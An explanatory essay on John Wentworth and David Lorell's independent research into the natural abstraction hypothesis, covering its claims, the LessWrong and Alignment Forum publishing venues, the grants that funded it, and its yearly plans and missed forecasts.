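# Natural abstraction research outside institutions: small grants, public posts and their results

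## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says and where the work appeared

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that large systems in the world can be described by small summaries, and that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, learn roughly the same summaries. John Wentworth began developing it in 2019, and David Lorell later joined him. They have worked outside any university or company, with funding from one-off grants, and first published most of their results as posts on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

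The hypothesis belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. People can only describe what they want in human concepts, such as a healthy child or a clean river. An AI system forms its own concepts from data, and these may not match the human ones. If they did, researchers could look for the human concept inside the system and use it to state the goal.

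### The three claims

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that announced his plan to test it. He started from the observation that people value trees, cars and other people rather than arrangements of particles. In a person's model of the world these are latent variables, quantities that a mind cannot observe directly but infers to explain patterns in what it observes. To give an AI system a human goal, someone has to work out what those variables correspond to in the physical world, or in the system's own model of it.

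By an abstraction, he meant a summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting distant things and drops the rest. A gear, for example, consists of an enormous number of moving atoms, but anyone who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned.

He divided the hypothesis into three claims and named them abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

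Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems, as for the gear, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. More exactly, the internal details of two distant parts are statistically independent once you know the summaries. If you know the gear's angle, learning the position of one of its atoms gives you no more information about a wheel at the other end of the machine. Wentworth expects this to be common partly because of chaos. Balls bouncing in a closed box without losing energy keep their number, their total energy and the volume they move in. Even slight uncertainty about their starting positions grows until only these quantities, which are the ones in the ideal gas law, help to predict their later state.

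In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, Wentworth explained "far away" to the host, Daniel Filan, without relying on physical distance. He described a series of nested boundaries around a thing, placed so that the inside can affect the outside only through the boundary. Filan objected with the example of a house that has two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone indoors. Wentworth agreed that different summaries would then matter in different directions, so the *Simpsons* episode would be a relevant abstraction only within the first antenna's beam.

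Wentworth's evidence for abstractability is mostly the record of science. Billions of things could affect how fast a sled goes down a hill, but experimenters get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen. He argued on a slide for a talk that something like this has to hold fairly often, or science would not work the way it does. That seems right, though the argument relies on the subjects where science has done best. Nobody has found a similarly small set of variables that determines election results, for example.

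Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts of everyday thought and language. Wentworth supported this claim by pointing to how fast children learn words. By his rough count in the AXRP interview, there are two to the power of two to the power of a million ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. A learner with no preference among them would need about two to the power of a million labelled pictures, but a small child needs one or two. Children must therefore start with a strong prior sense of what sort of thing a word could refer to, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from. Alternatively, evolution might have built a preference for certain concepts into human brains in particular, in which case an AI system would have no reason to share it.

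Convergence, the claim that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, matters most for alignment. Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He thought convergence also needed theorems about which learning systems learn which abstractions in which environments, and in 2021 he was not yet sure what those theorems should state.

### Universality and redundant information

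In March 2023 three other researchers published *Natural Abstractions*, a distillation of the programme. A distillation is a clearer, reorganised account of someone else's research, and it often supplies missing proofs. The three had confirmed their reading with Wentworth in person. They separated two claims that people tended to treat as one. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of information that persists as it travels, or that many parts of a system carry at once. For instance, every chunk of a gear carries the gear's angle, so an observer who could not see one chunk could still read the angle off the others.

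Either claim could be true without the other. For example, humans and AI systems might share the concept of a tree even if no formula about information picks out trees. The hope for alignment would then remain, but the theorems would be irrelevant to it.

The distillation's main example is a computer chip. At the lowest level, the chip contains far too many electrons to track. An engineer can ignore nearly all of that detail and follow the voltages at various points, or ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit. Each simplified description leaves out a great deal but still predicts what the computer will do, except in rare cases where the abstraction fails. There is reason to doubt that another mind would divide up the same chip in a wholly different way, because noise soon wipes out the effects of most low-level details. A mouse running from a cat, for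 example, has no use for the motion of each of the cat's hairs, but it does need the cat's position and direction, as would almost any other creature in the room, whatever its goals.

Universality breaks down into smaller claims. One is that minds draw on subsets of a common and fairly small stock of concepts. One observer may track a gear's speed and another its temperature or mass, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. Another claim is that the stock is roughly discrete. If it were continuous, one mind could track the gear's speed, a second a weighted sum of speed and temperature, and a third a slightly different sum, and there would be no clear answer to whether any two of them had the same concept. No one had settled which minds universality covers, either. Wentworth's working answer at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures",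 which seems intended to include both evolved brains and trained neural networks.

The evidence on universality in 2023 was mixed. Separately trained image-recognition networks often contained similar circuits, and researchers could often match one network's internal representations to another's. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had learned chess concepts that human players use. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on small problems in group theory and found that they learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data. The evidence from animal brains is also mixed. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, but these neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of only some species. All this supports a weak form of universality, in which some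 systems share some concepts. Alignment needs the shared concepts to include the ones people care about, which these comparisons do not establish.

From the end of 2023 Wentworth and Lorell centred the mathematics on a new object, the natural latent. This is a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts of a system and can still be recovered when any one part is missing. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives dogs as an example. What is true of dogs in general is a natural latent between individual dogs: given the general facts, knowing one dog's details doesn't help you predict another's, and you could learn the general facts even if any one dog were left out. In a draft of their later paper, Wentworth and Lorell considered two agents who predict the same observations but explain them with different internal variables. The finished version, *Natural Latents*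 (2025), presents the natural latent conditions as both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that such agents can translate between their concepts. The guarantee holds only in principle, and the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

If the hypothesis is true, it would help alignment in more than one way. Wentworth said in the interview that it would narrow the search for human values, since a researcher could ignore every goal about quantum fields and consider only goals about large, familiar things. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's page about its plans, goes further and says that if a system's model of the world already contains an accurate representation of human values, engineers could build a fairly simple optimiser around the model and aim it at that representation. The group adds that this is far from a sufficient plan for safety.

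### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Wentworth's slide summarising the hypothesis ends with a reference to a LessWrong post for the details. Most of the programme's work also appeared as LessWrong posts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. A nonprofit team now runs it on donations. Anyone can open an account and write about almost anything. Moderators review every new post and each new user's first contribution, and they turn some newcomers away. They give front-page status to posts of lasting general interest and leave the rest as personal blog posts. Each week they also email about three selected posts to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers by January 2025.

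LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. Writers earn karma from everything they post, and the votes of people with more karma count for more. The site asks readers to vote up what they want to see more of, so a high score measures interest among regulars, and a post with a flawed proof can get one. Wentworth's 2021 announcement stood at 168 points, with 41 comments, on the site's *Natural Abstraction* page, its index of posts on the subject. Most of the criticism happens in the comments, which anyone with an account can usually join. But a writer with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments under their own front-page posts and ban particular users from commenting there.

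The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a more selective site only for alignment research. The LessWrong team built and maintains it, and an independent board with representatives of the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum had about 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Everything on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, where it shows a second karma score from Forum members beside the ordinary one. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the piece. Since August 2021 they have also been able to submit work directly to the Forum. They get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the piece is rejected, and it is public on LessWrong in the meantime.

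The team argued that publishing work immediately and letting readers rate its quality would serve a young field better than journals and conferences. As a rule of thumb, it welcomed any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop, which leaves room for half-finished work. Membership is harder to get, and a professional job in alignment does not guarantee it. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* complains of a refusal after a long and opaque process.

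Each year, LessWrong users review posts that are between one and two years old. LessWrong likens this to peer review, though it happens much later than a journal's. *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement for the round on posts from 2024, explains the procedure. Eligible users first cast preliminary votes from a budget of 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more points (a vote of strength 4 uses 10, one of strength 9 uses 45). Posts with at least two positive votes go into a month of discussion, during which people write reviews. Any post that gets a review goes on to a final vote, and the moderators use the result to choose a "best of" collection.

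*Voting results for the 2024 Review* records that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. Of those, 671 received nominations, 196 ended with at least one review and a positive total, and 50 made the collection. The 94 reviewers and 363 voters chose what to read, so a technical post gets a close check only if someone competent wants to do it. One commenter on the announcement objected that the process looks for the site's best posts and doesn't try to find ones that were popular and false. The process can still produce useful criticism. For example, the person who reviewed Wentworth's 2021 announcement thought the project very worthy and asked what would count as a success or a failure of the test.

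### Independent researchers and lab teams

An independent researcher lives on grants and sets their own agenda, with no employer or supervisor. They can drop a line of work overnight and publish a rough argument the day they think of it. But they have no engineers to build experiments, no computing cluster, nobody whose job is to read their drafts, and no income after the current grant ends unless they win another. A lab team is a salaried research group inside a company, institute or university, with colleagues, engineers, computing resources and internal review. Its members usually have less say over what they study, and often over what they may publish and when.

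Independent researchers get some of the infrastructure they lack from others. When asked in 2022 what infrastructure he found useful, Wentworth named LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, and the Lightcone and Constellation offices, which were shared workplaces in Berkeley. He also saw room for people to write distillations full time, as he was writing them for his own work and found it slow. Natural abstraction research remains small by a lab's standards. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of safety research, puts it at between one and ten full-time equivalents and lists four people, including Wentworth and Lorell.

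### A short chronology

A first grant paid for Wentworth's work on abstraction in 2019, and his earliest post in LessWrong's index, a toy model of a medical sensor, dates from 11 December of that year. On 6 April 2021 he announced the project to test the hypothesis, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose grants paid for much of the programme. The three-author distillation followed on 16 March 2023. A post of 27 December 2023 gave the first full mathematical treatment of natural latents, and in September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell put their paper on arXiv, a public server for papers that does not require peer review. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, a series of updates on the programme's direction, they reported that they had kept publishing about natural latents that year but had shifted their main effort to finding the next piece of the theory, which they described as wide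 open. Wentworth was still active on LessWrong that winter, when he reviewed *On Green*, a post on another subject, for the annual review of 2024's posts, which on the site's usual calendar ran from December 2025 into January 2026.

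## The case for working alone, and the grants that paid for it

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried different things over the next year, and got his first grant for alignment research in late 2019. In 2021 he wrote a guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. By then he was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and set his own agenda. He gave mostly practical advice in the guide, but began by arguing that alignment suits independent researchers unusually well.

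### The argument for independence

Wentworth started from the view that alignment researchers have no agreed way to frame their problems. He called the field preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science solve problems within a paradigm, which is a shared set of questions, methods and standards. Wentworth thought alignment had no paradigm because it was largely a problem that hadn't happened yet, on technology that nobody had invented.

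He concluded that the field needs people who will come up with new frames and who are not committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organisations. Independent researchers have no such commitments, so they fit this need.

The claim about frames was fair in 2021 for Wentworth's area, agent foundations, which is the study of what an agent is and how one could reason about a world that contains it. It was less true of other areas, where some projects had a fairly ordinary standard of success. For example, the round of grants described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, which also funded Wentworth, included $3,273 for David Reber to help build a working demonstration of an agent that other researchers had already specified in a paper.

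The claim also gets weaker as a programme moves from theory to testing. By April 2021 Wentworth had a theoretical framework, and the grant he received that month was for testing it. Unlike a lab team, an independent researcher usually lacks the people needed to build and run experiments.

Wentworth's historical example for the idea that new frames come from people outside existing agendas was Kuhn's description of optics before Newton. Writers on optics were free to choose their own experiments, but each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they responded to rival schools as much as to nature. This describes work without a paradigm well, but it doesn't show whether the people who eventually supply one tend to work alone.

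Wentworth also quoted Adam Shimi, another independent researcher, who warned that people trying to do something new usually pick an obvious idea that everyone before them picked too. Wentworth advised using knowledge that others in the field don't have, as he had done with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. This seems like good advice, but a tenured professor with an unusual background could follow it too. Wentworth distinguished self-employment from setting your own agenda, since some self-employed researchers work under a mentor. His argument mostly supports the freedom to choose your own problem, and living on grants is one way to get that freedom.

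Adam Gleave, then one of the Long-Term Future Fund's three regular managers, was more cautious. In the fund's May 2021 report, he wrote that he sets "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research because he thinks it is hard to be productive in isolation. He was explaining a $60,000 grant to Shimi for a year of independent work, and gave three reasons for making an exception. Shimi had research experience from a PhD. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, was mentoring him for about an hour a week, which provided some accountability and a second perspective. Shimi also wanted to work at an organisation eventually, but the pandemic had made it hard to find a job at one.

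Wentworth fits Gleave's list poorly. He never went to graduate school, mentioned no mentor, and was urging other people to leave academia. His record of published posts isn't on the list, but it counted for a great deal with the other managers.

Gleave and Wentworth could both be right, because a field can need new frames and still waste most of the money it spends on people looking for them alone. Wentworth limited his advice to people who already had broad technical skills, probably at graduate level, and who would enjoy having no template to follow. He didn't estimate how many such people there are or how many would succeed. The main question is whether a funder can identify them in advance.

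### What an application took

Wentworth described the process from the applicant's side, with some help from Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager. The form was short. Wentworth said that each application took him about a day's attention and that he usually got a decision in about a month. Decisions took about as long when the fund was much larger. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days over a period ending in April 2023, during which the fund paid out 327 grants. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, and half of those it didn't reject at first sight.

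Applicants had to explain what they planned to do and why it would help. Habryka wished people would write as if emailing him about their plans, rather than addressing the general public. Wentworth recommended preparing with two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to both got funded. He also thought managers cared more about whether a project could plausibly be useful than about whether they agreed with the applicant's views.

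According to Wentworth's summary of Habryka's rough model, an applicant usually had to convince the managers in one of three ways:

- write an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy, which few people managed;
- have a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted, which in practice meant an existing alignment researcher;
- have public writing, such as LessWrong posts and comments, that shows the same understanding and strategy.

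Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing. Newcomers have few contacts, and a one-day application leaves little room to explain an unfamiliar way of thinking. In a settled field, an applicant could cite a known problem and a standard method, and the reviewer would already know the background. Here the applicant also had to explain why the problems are central, where the intuitions come from, and what success would look like. Posts supplied that background before the application arrived. Over time they also made the other two routes easier, because writers made contacts through discussion and learned which explanations worked.

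The ease of applying is therefore a little misleading. Wentworth called the application "a drop in the bucket" next to the writing that came before it, which a new researcher does without pay. He got his first grant about a year after leaving his job, and he had been writing on LessWrong before he quit. He thought that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted to do could get there in a few months. Even so, this way of funding research favours people who have savings or a job that leaves them some energy in the evenings.

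Grant funding also gives researchers a reason to post besides getting comments. Wentworth wrote that explaining your frames and strategy helps the field build a paradigm, and that for you it is "a necessary step to get paid". University researchers publish papers partly for the same reason, but a fund manager could read Wentworth's plans and half-finished arguments in the order he had them, without waiting for a journal.

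### The grants

Habryka (2019) reported Wentworth's first grant, $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about). Wentworth planned to use real-world systems to get quick feedback on the theory. He had recently attended MIRI's summer programme for researchers, where he proposed some directions that excited MIRI researchers, and several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. Habryka also wrote that one of the main reasons for the grant was Wentworth's Alignment Forum posts and the substantive replies they had drawn from several top researchers.

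The $35,000 grant of spring 2021 paid for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. Later that year Wentworth asked for $50,000 to cover six months of general research. The LTFF recommended this grant to a private funder, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' report on the fund's grants for late 2021, because its managers believed at the time that such an open-ended grant might include work that a charity could not pay for. They intended to make similar grants through their own organisation in future. The two grants total $85,000, close to the $90,000 Wentworth expected to earn that year, which suggests that the private funder did pay.

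Two larger LTFF grants, $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2023, probably supported him over the next few years. Both amounts are unconfirmed, so the totals below are shown with and without them.

By 2025 the money came from a different source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives away part of his fortune. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and, separately, $230,000 for research led by Lorell. The receiving charity for both is Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong.

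| Year | Amount | Funder | Recipient and purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $30,000 | LTFF | Wentworth: a theory of abstraction | Habryka |
| Spring 2021 | $35,000 | LTFF | Wentworth: tools to test the hypothesis | Long-Term Future Fund |
| Late 2021 | $50,000 | Private funder, on the LTFF's recommendation | Wentworth: six months of general research | Bergal and colleagues |
| Late 2021 | $45,000 | LTFF | Aysajan Eziz: nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth | Bergal and colleagues |
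| 2022 | $180,000 | LTFF | Wentworth | Unconfirmed |
| 2023 | $200,000 | LTFF | Wentworth | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | $258,000 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Wentworth: general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | $230,000 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | Lorell: general support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The confirmed grants to Wentworth total $373,000, or $753,000 with the two unconfirmed ones. Including the grants to Lorell and Eziz raises these totals to $648,000 and $1,028,000. The SFF figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some might not become grants if the logistics are too difficult. But it had already awarded $200,000 of Wentworth's sum and $130,000 of Lorell's as "speculation grants", which it makes before a round finishes and then deducts from the final amount.

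For comparison, the LTFF's spring 2021 round gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing at a new lab in Cambridge, and gave one student $250,000 for a PhD. By the larger total, natural abstraction research has cost about as much over six years as four such doctorates. The natural abstraction grants mostly paid for the researchers' time. None of their published descriptions mentions engineers or computing, though Krueger's grant explicitly covered computing.

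The conditions also became looser. In 2019 and 2021 the LTFF paid for stated projects, but the $50,000 was for whatever Wentworth thought best, and SFF's money is "general support". Hubinger, who evaluated the $50,000 application for the LTFF, was comfortable with this because he considered Wentworth experienced enough for open-ended work. Wentworth could now take the theory in any direction, and his funding no longer depended on any particular result. The programme kept receiving funding after it missed its experimental targets.

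Grants probably paid less than a company job, at least at first. A reader commenting on the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023) quoted the fund's rule of thumb of offering roughly 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry, especially if they were new and unproven.

Competition for money has grown since Wentworth wrote his guide. In 2021 he wrote that the main funder complained of having too few good projects to fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has helped to evaluate SFF applications three times, remembered struggling to find worthy ones that year. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he wrote that there were even more high-quality applications than the year before, and that many applicants were growing beyond the fund's ability to support them. Wentworth and Lorell together still received about 1.4% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended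 in 2025.

Neither appears to have a publicly announced 2026 grant so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to announce its 2026 recommendations through the autumn and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

### The decision of 2021

The LTFF published its fullest reasons for the $35,000 grant. Six managers took part in the round: Gleave, Habryka, the chair Asya Bergal, and three guests, Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen. Four of them gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one didn't score it. The fund listed the grant first among the highlights of a round worth about $1.65 million, though it was one of the smaller grants in that list.

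Hubinger, who wrote the explanation, found the project exciting on his own view of the problem, because understanding abstractions should help researchers understand how AI models work inside. His favourite of Wentworth's posts was *Alignment By Default*, which argued that trained models have a non-negligible chance of using much the same abstractions as people, and so of turning out aligned without special effort. Whether that is true matters a great deal for safety strategy. Hubinger didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own mind very much, but he thought its relevance was a sign that the work was pointed in the right direction.

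Hubinger added that he would have supported the grant even if the project had not excited him. Wentworth had done a lot of good work, and Hubinger thought people with such a record should get "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable working on ideas that others don't find exciting. He made the same argument in the same round for the small grant to Reber, who was going to work with Michael Cohen, an established researcher. This seems to have been Hubinger's general policy rather than a favour to Wentworth.

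There is a good case for the policy. If the field lacks new frames, reviewers will often fail to see the value of a new one, and a fund that pays only for what its managers already find convincing will mostly pay for familiar ideas. Past work is then a better guide than the current proposal. But someone has to judge the past work too. A university normally grants tenure after years of review, including letters from specialists elsewhere. Hubinger relied on his own reading of the posts and the opinions of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two MIRI researchers who were very positive about Wentworth. He argued that MIRI researchers were a good group to ask about agent foundations, which seems right, but they were also a small group with similar interests.

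The comparison with tenure is also limited because the LTFF could not promise to keep paying. Wentworth needed another grant within the year. In the discussion of the April 2023 grants, someone answered the question about pay by saying that prestige and tenure are a significant part of a professor's compensation, while the fund could only really offer money. Hubinger could offer Wentworth a friendly reception the next time he applied, and did so later in 2021, writing that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him.

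Hubinger listed no risks for the $35,000 grant. Other entries in the same report are more candid. Gleave, for example, noted that Shimi's earlier work in computer science had only six citations. The LTFF shows each write-up to the grantee before publishing it and takes their preferences into account, so the absence of criticism isn't strong evidence that none of the managers had doubts, and one of them did give a lower score.

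### Three risks of working alone

The most useful criticism of independent research in that report is in the entry on Tegan McCaslin's third LTFF grant, $80,401 for research on AI forecasting and strategy. Daniel Eth supported the grant but was unsure that independent work was the best arrangement for her. He explained his worries at length, partly because he thought they applied to other long-term independent researchers.

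He considered the largest danger to be drift, in which a researcher's work becomes detached from the field's actual concerns and ends up with negligible value. Another danger is weak feedback, both on individual projects and on the researcher's skills. Good independent work can also get little attention, because its author doesn't belong to an organisation or network where people would naturally share it.

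Eth suggested that McCaslin share more of her intermediate work, and share it more widely, for instance on a public forum. Readers might comment on it, and more of them would learn what she was working on. Wentworth already did something close to this by keeping a public research log, where he posted plans, partial results, updates and corrections as he worked.

But Eth offered this as a remedy for weak feedback and little traction, and didn't claim that it would prevent drift. He thought McCaslin avoided drift because of her research judgement and her understanding of the relevant areas. Wentworth clearly had traction, since leading researchers read his posts and two funders paid for more of them. Drift is harder to rule out, because a forum's readers can share an author's assumptions and enjoy following a line of theory that has stopped being useful to anyone else.

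Posting also doesn't guarantee feedback. Wentworth warned newcomers that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong with a post takes a lot of work. He advised writing to people directly to ask for their opinion. Colleagues in a lab can be just as busy, but a lab can make reviewing drafts part of someone's job.

### Funders, forum and reviewers

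The people who funded the programme, ran the forums and vouched for the work were often the same. Habryka is the clearest example. He led the team, now Lightcone Infrastructure, that built the current LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He ran the site where Wentworth published and treated Wentworth's reception there as evidence for a grant. He also wrote the reasons for the 2019 grant, sat on the fund in 2021, and supplied the advice about applications that Wentworth passed on to others. He later headed the charity that received SFF's money on Wentworth's behalf.

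Wentworth proposed his early research directions at MIRI's summer programme. Hubinger worked at MIRI when he recommended the 2021 grant, and the other two people whose opinions he cited were colleagues of his. In 2025, two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were among the twelve people who evaluated applications for SFF.

The two funders were also connected, as the LTFF was applying to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million in May 2021. In the same round that it funded Wentworth's project, the LTFF gave Daniel Filan $5,280 towards AXRP, the podcast on which Wentworth later explained the hypothesis.

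None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly. The LTFF had a practice of recusal. Hubinger took no part in the vote on Shimi, whom he was mentoring, and Gleave and Habryka stayed out of the decision on Filan's podcast. The fund recorded no recusal for Wentworth, but reading an applicant's posts is hardly a conflict of interest. The closeness also had benefits, because few people could follow the mathematics in 2021, and a reviewer who had already read two years of posts could judge an application in a month.

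The drawback is that a grant, a high karma score and praise from a senior researcher are weaker evidence together than they seem, because they came largely from people who read the same forum and talked to one another. If those people overrated the natural abstraction hypothesis, both their grants and their praise would have reflected the mistake.

SFF's process in 2025 was somewhat broader. Its evaluators worked in three groups, the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, and each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant. For Wentworth, the Main Track recommended $108,000, the Freedom Track $120,000 and the Fairness Track nothing, and an average across all the evaluators added $30,000. Lorell's sum has a similar breakdown. The Fairness Track gave nothing to most applicants, so we can infer little from its zeros. SFF says that its method tends to favour projects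 that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone likes. That is a reasonable way to fund unusual research, but it means that the $258,000 total doesn't show that the evaluators generally agreed on the work's value.

In spring 2021 Hubinger also recommended $33,000 for an alignment researcher who wished to remain anonymous. For additional accountability, the managers asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who had no role at the fund, to look at the grant, and he thought it "pretty solid". Hubinger mentioned no outside reviewer for Wentworth's application, though one would not have been hard to find. The evidence supporting that application was already public, so anyone could check it.

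## What was posted, how often, and what stayed unpublished

The evidence was public because Wentworth had been keeping a research log on LessWrong since 2019. The log contains several kinds of post, and a reader needs to know which kind a post is before deciding how much weight to give it.

### The kinds of post

Wentworth announced the project on 6 April 2021 in a post explaining what he planned to test. The post also links to many related posts, as Wentworth notes on a talk slide recommending it. Nine days after the announcement, he posted *Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation*, an early technical result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

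Wentworth posted the second instalment of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a progress update, on 20 September 2021. He had given himself six months before stopping to reassess, and the post described how that time had gone. He had hoped to extend his linear method to more complicated systems by treating each small region of a system as roughly linear, so that he could switch quickly between experiments and theory.

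This plan failed because of chaos. Wentworth needed to know which information survives in a chaotic system, as the total energy does for balls in a box. Such a system's path leaves any small region, travels a long way and eventually returns close to where it started, so by looking only inside the region you can measure how fast nearby paths separate, but not what information the system will finally lose. Wentworth went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing".

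He was equally open about his misjudgements. He dismissed one idea as a dead end, but returned to it two and a half months later, and it became the theorem he was most excited about. He also advised readers to skip one of his posts unless they wanted dense mathematics. A published paper would normally leave out these details. At the end he wrote that he felt "very close" to the first big milestone, a program that takes in a detailed simulation of a system and returns its natural abstractions.

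Other posts are introductions. Wentworth wrote *Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (9 June 2020) for people who had read none of his other posts on the subject. The theory then changed enough to need new introductions. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (14 October 2024) takes about three minutes to read. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, also short, begins with Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about a set of numbers. Alice thinks the numbers come from rolls of a biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network.

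Proof sketches are short technical posts that argue informally for a mathematical result. For example, Wentworth proposed a new starting point for the theory in *The Lightcone Theorem: A Better Foundation For Natural Abstraction?* (15 May 2023).

The next day he posted a bounty, offering $500 for a result about channel capacity, which is the most information that a signal can carry. He and Lorell posted two more in 2025. On 21 April they offered $500 to settle whether a simpler kind of natural latent would always be enough, and on 6 May they offered two prizes of $500 for a related question. The bounties are the easiest posts for an outsider to interpret because each one specifies a problem its authors hadn't solved.

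The remaining kind is the yearly strategy post, *The Plan*, which Wentworth has written around the end of every year since 2021.

### How many posts there were

A copy of the *Natural Abstraction* index on LessWrong from 2 February 2026 lists 81 posts. Wentworth wrote 13 of them alone and six with Lorell.

| Year | All posts in the index | By Wentworth, alone or with Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1 |
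| 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 4 | 3 |
| 2022 | 17 | 3 |
| 2023 | 32 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 | 5 |
| 2025 | 8 | 1 |

Other people's posts account for nearly all of the rise to 2023 and the fall afterwards. Some of these posts are slight. For example, eight of the 32 posts from 2023 are links to outside research, all from one user, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea. Much of that research compares language models with brain scans.

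The index is incomplete, so these figures understate Wentworth's output. It leaves out the 2021, 2024 and 2025 editions of *The Plan*, both bounties from 2025, and the 2021 post containing the theorem he was very pleased with. These omissions include some of the programme's most important posts.

Wentworth posts far more often than the table suggests, but mostly about other topics. His LessWrong profile, johnswentworth, shows 20 posts between 9 October 2024 and 10 July 2025, or about two a month. Only four were directly about natural abstraction: the two bounties, a short introduction and that year's *Plan*. Others were about romantic relationships, emotions and epigenetics. His most popular post of the period, *Orienting Toward Wizard Power*, had 542 points by July 2025, while the bounties had 89 and 73.

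### The yearly plans

Wentworth published the first edition of *The Plan* on 10 December 2021. He wanted to clear up the basic confusions about what an agent is, and then build an AI system that correctly learns human values and pursues them. He gave this a better than 50% chance of working in time, and his median estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 10 to 15 years.

He also made some predictions that readers could check sooner. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, while he worked on other things. He expected alignment to have a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years, which means by the end of 2026. He expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself by then, even if no one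 else adopted it. If AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he said, he would change course and put something together from the best understanding available.

In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, published on 1 December, he reported that the algorithms for simulated environments "basically didn't happen". He had agreed to almost every conference and workshop in the first half of the year, which he now considered a mistake. He had also spent time training new researchers, mostly through MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors. Theory had gone much faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He said this could be a warning sign of a theory losing contact with reality, but thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

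Wentworth nevertheless judged that the plan was going well, because progress matched his private estimate that it would take eight years. He had not published that estimate in 2021, so readers could check only his public forecast for the algorithms, which he had missed. He later described the private estimate as about three years for the core theory and five for putting it into practice. This gave readers another date to check, since the theory was due around the end of 2024.

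He also changed the goal from aiming directly at human values to finding out which targets an AI system could naturally express in its own concepts. One candidate was corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it. He made a new forecast, with 40% confidence, that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

The 2023 edition of *The Plan*, dated 29 December, starts from the beginning for new readers and takes about half an hour to read. Wentworth argued that natural abstraction is a "robust bottleneck", a problem that blocks many different routes to alignment, so working on it would make sense even if his preferred route failed. He compared this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, when fast prototyping and good measurements would have helped whichever design turned out to work. This is a sensible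 way to plan under uncertainty, but it is harder to score than a forecast with a date, because if one route fails, Wentworth can reply that the same problem blocks the others.

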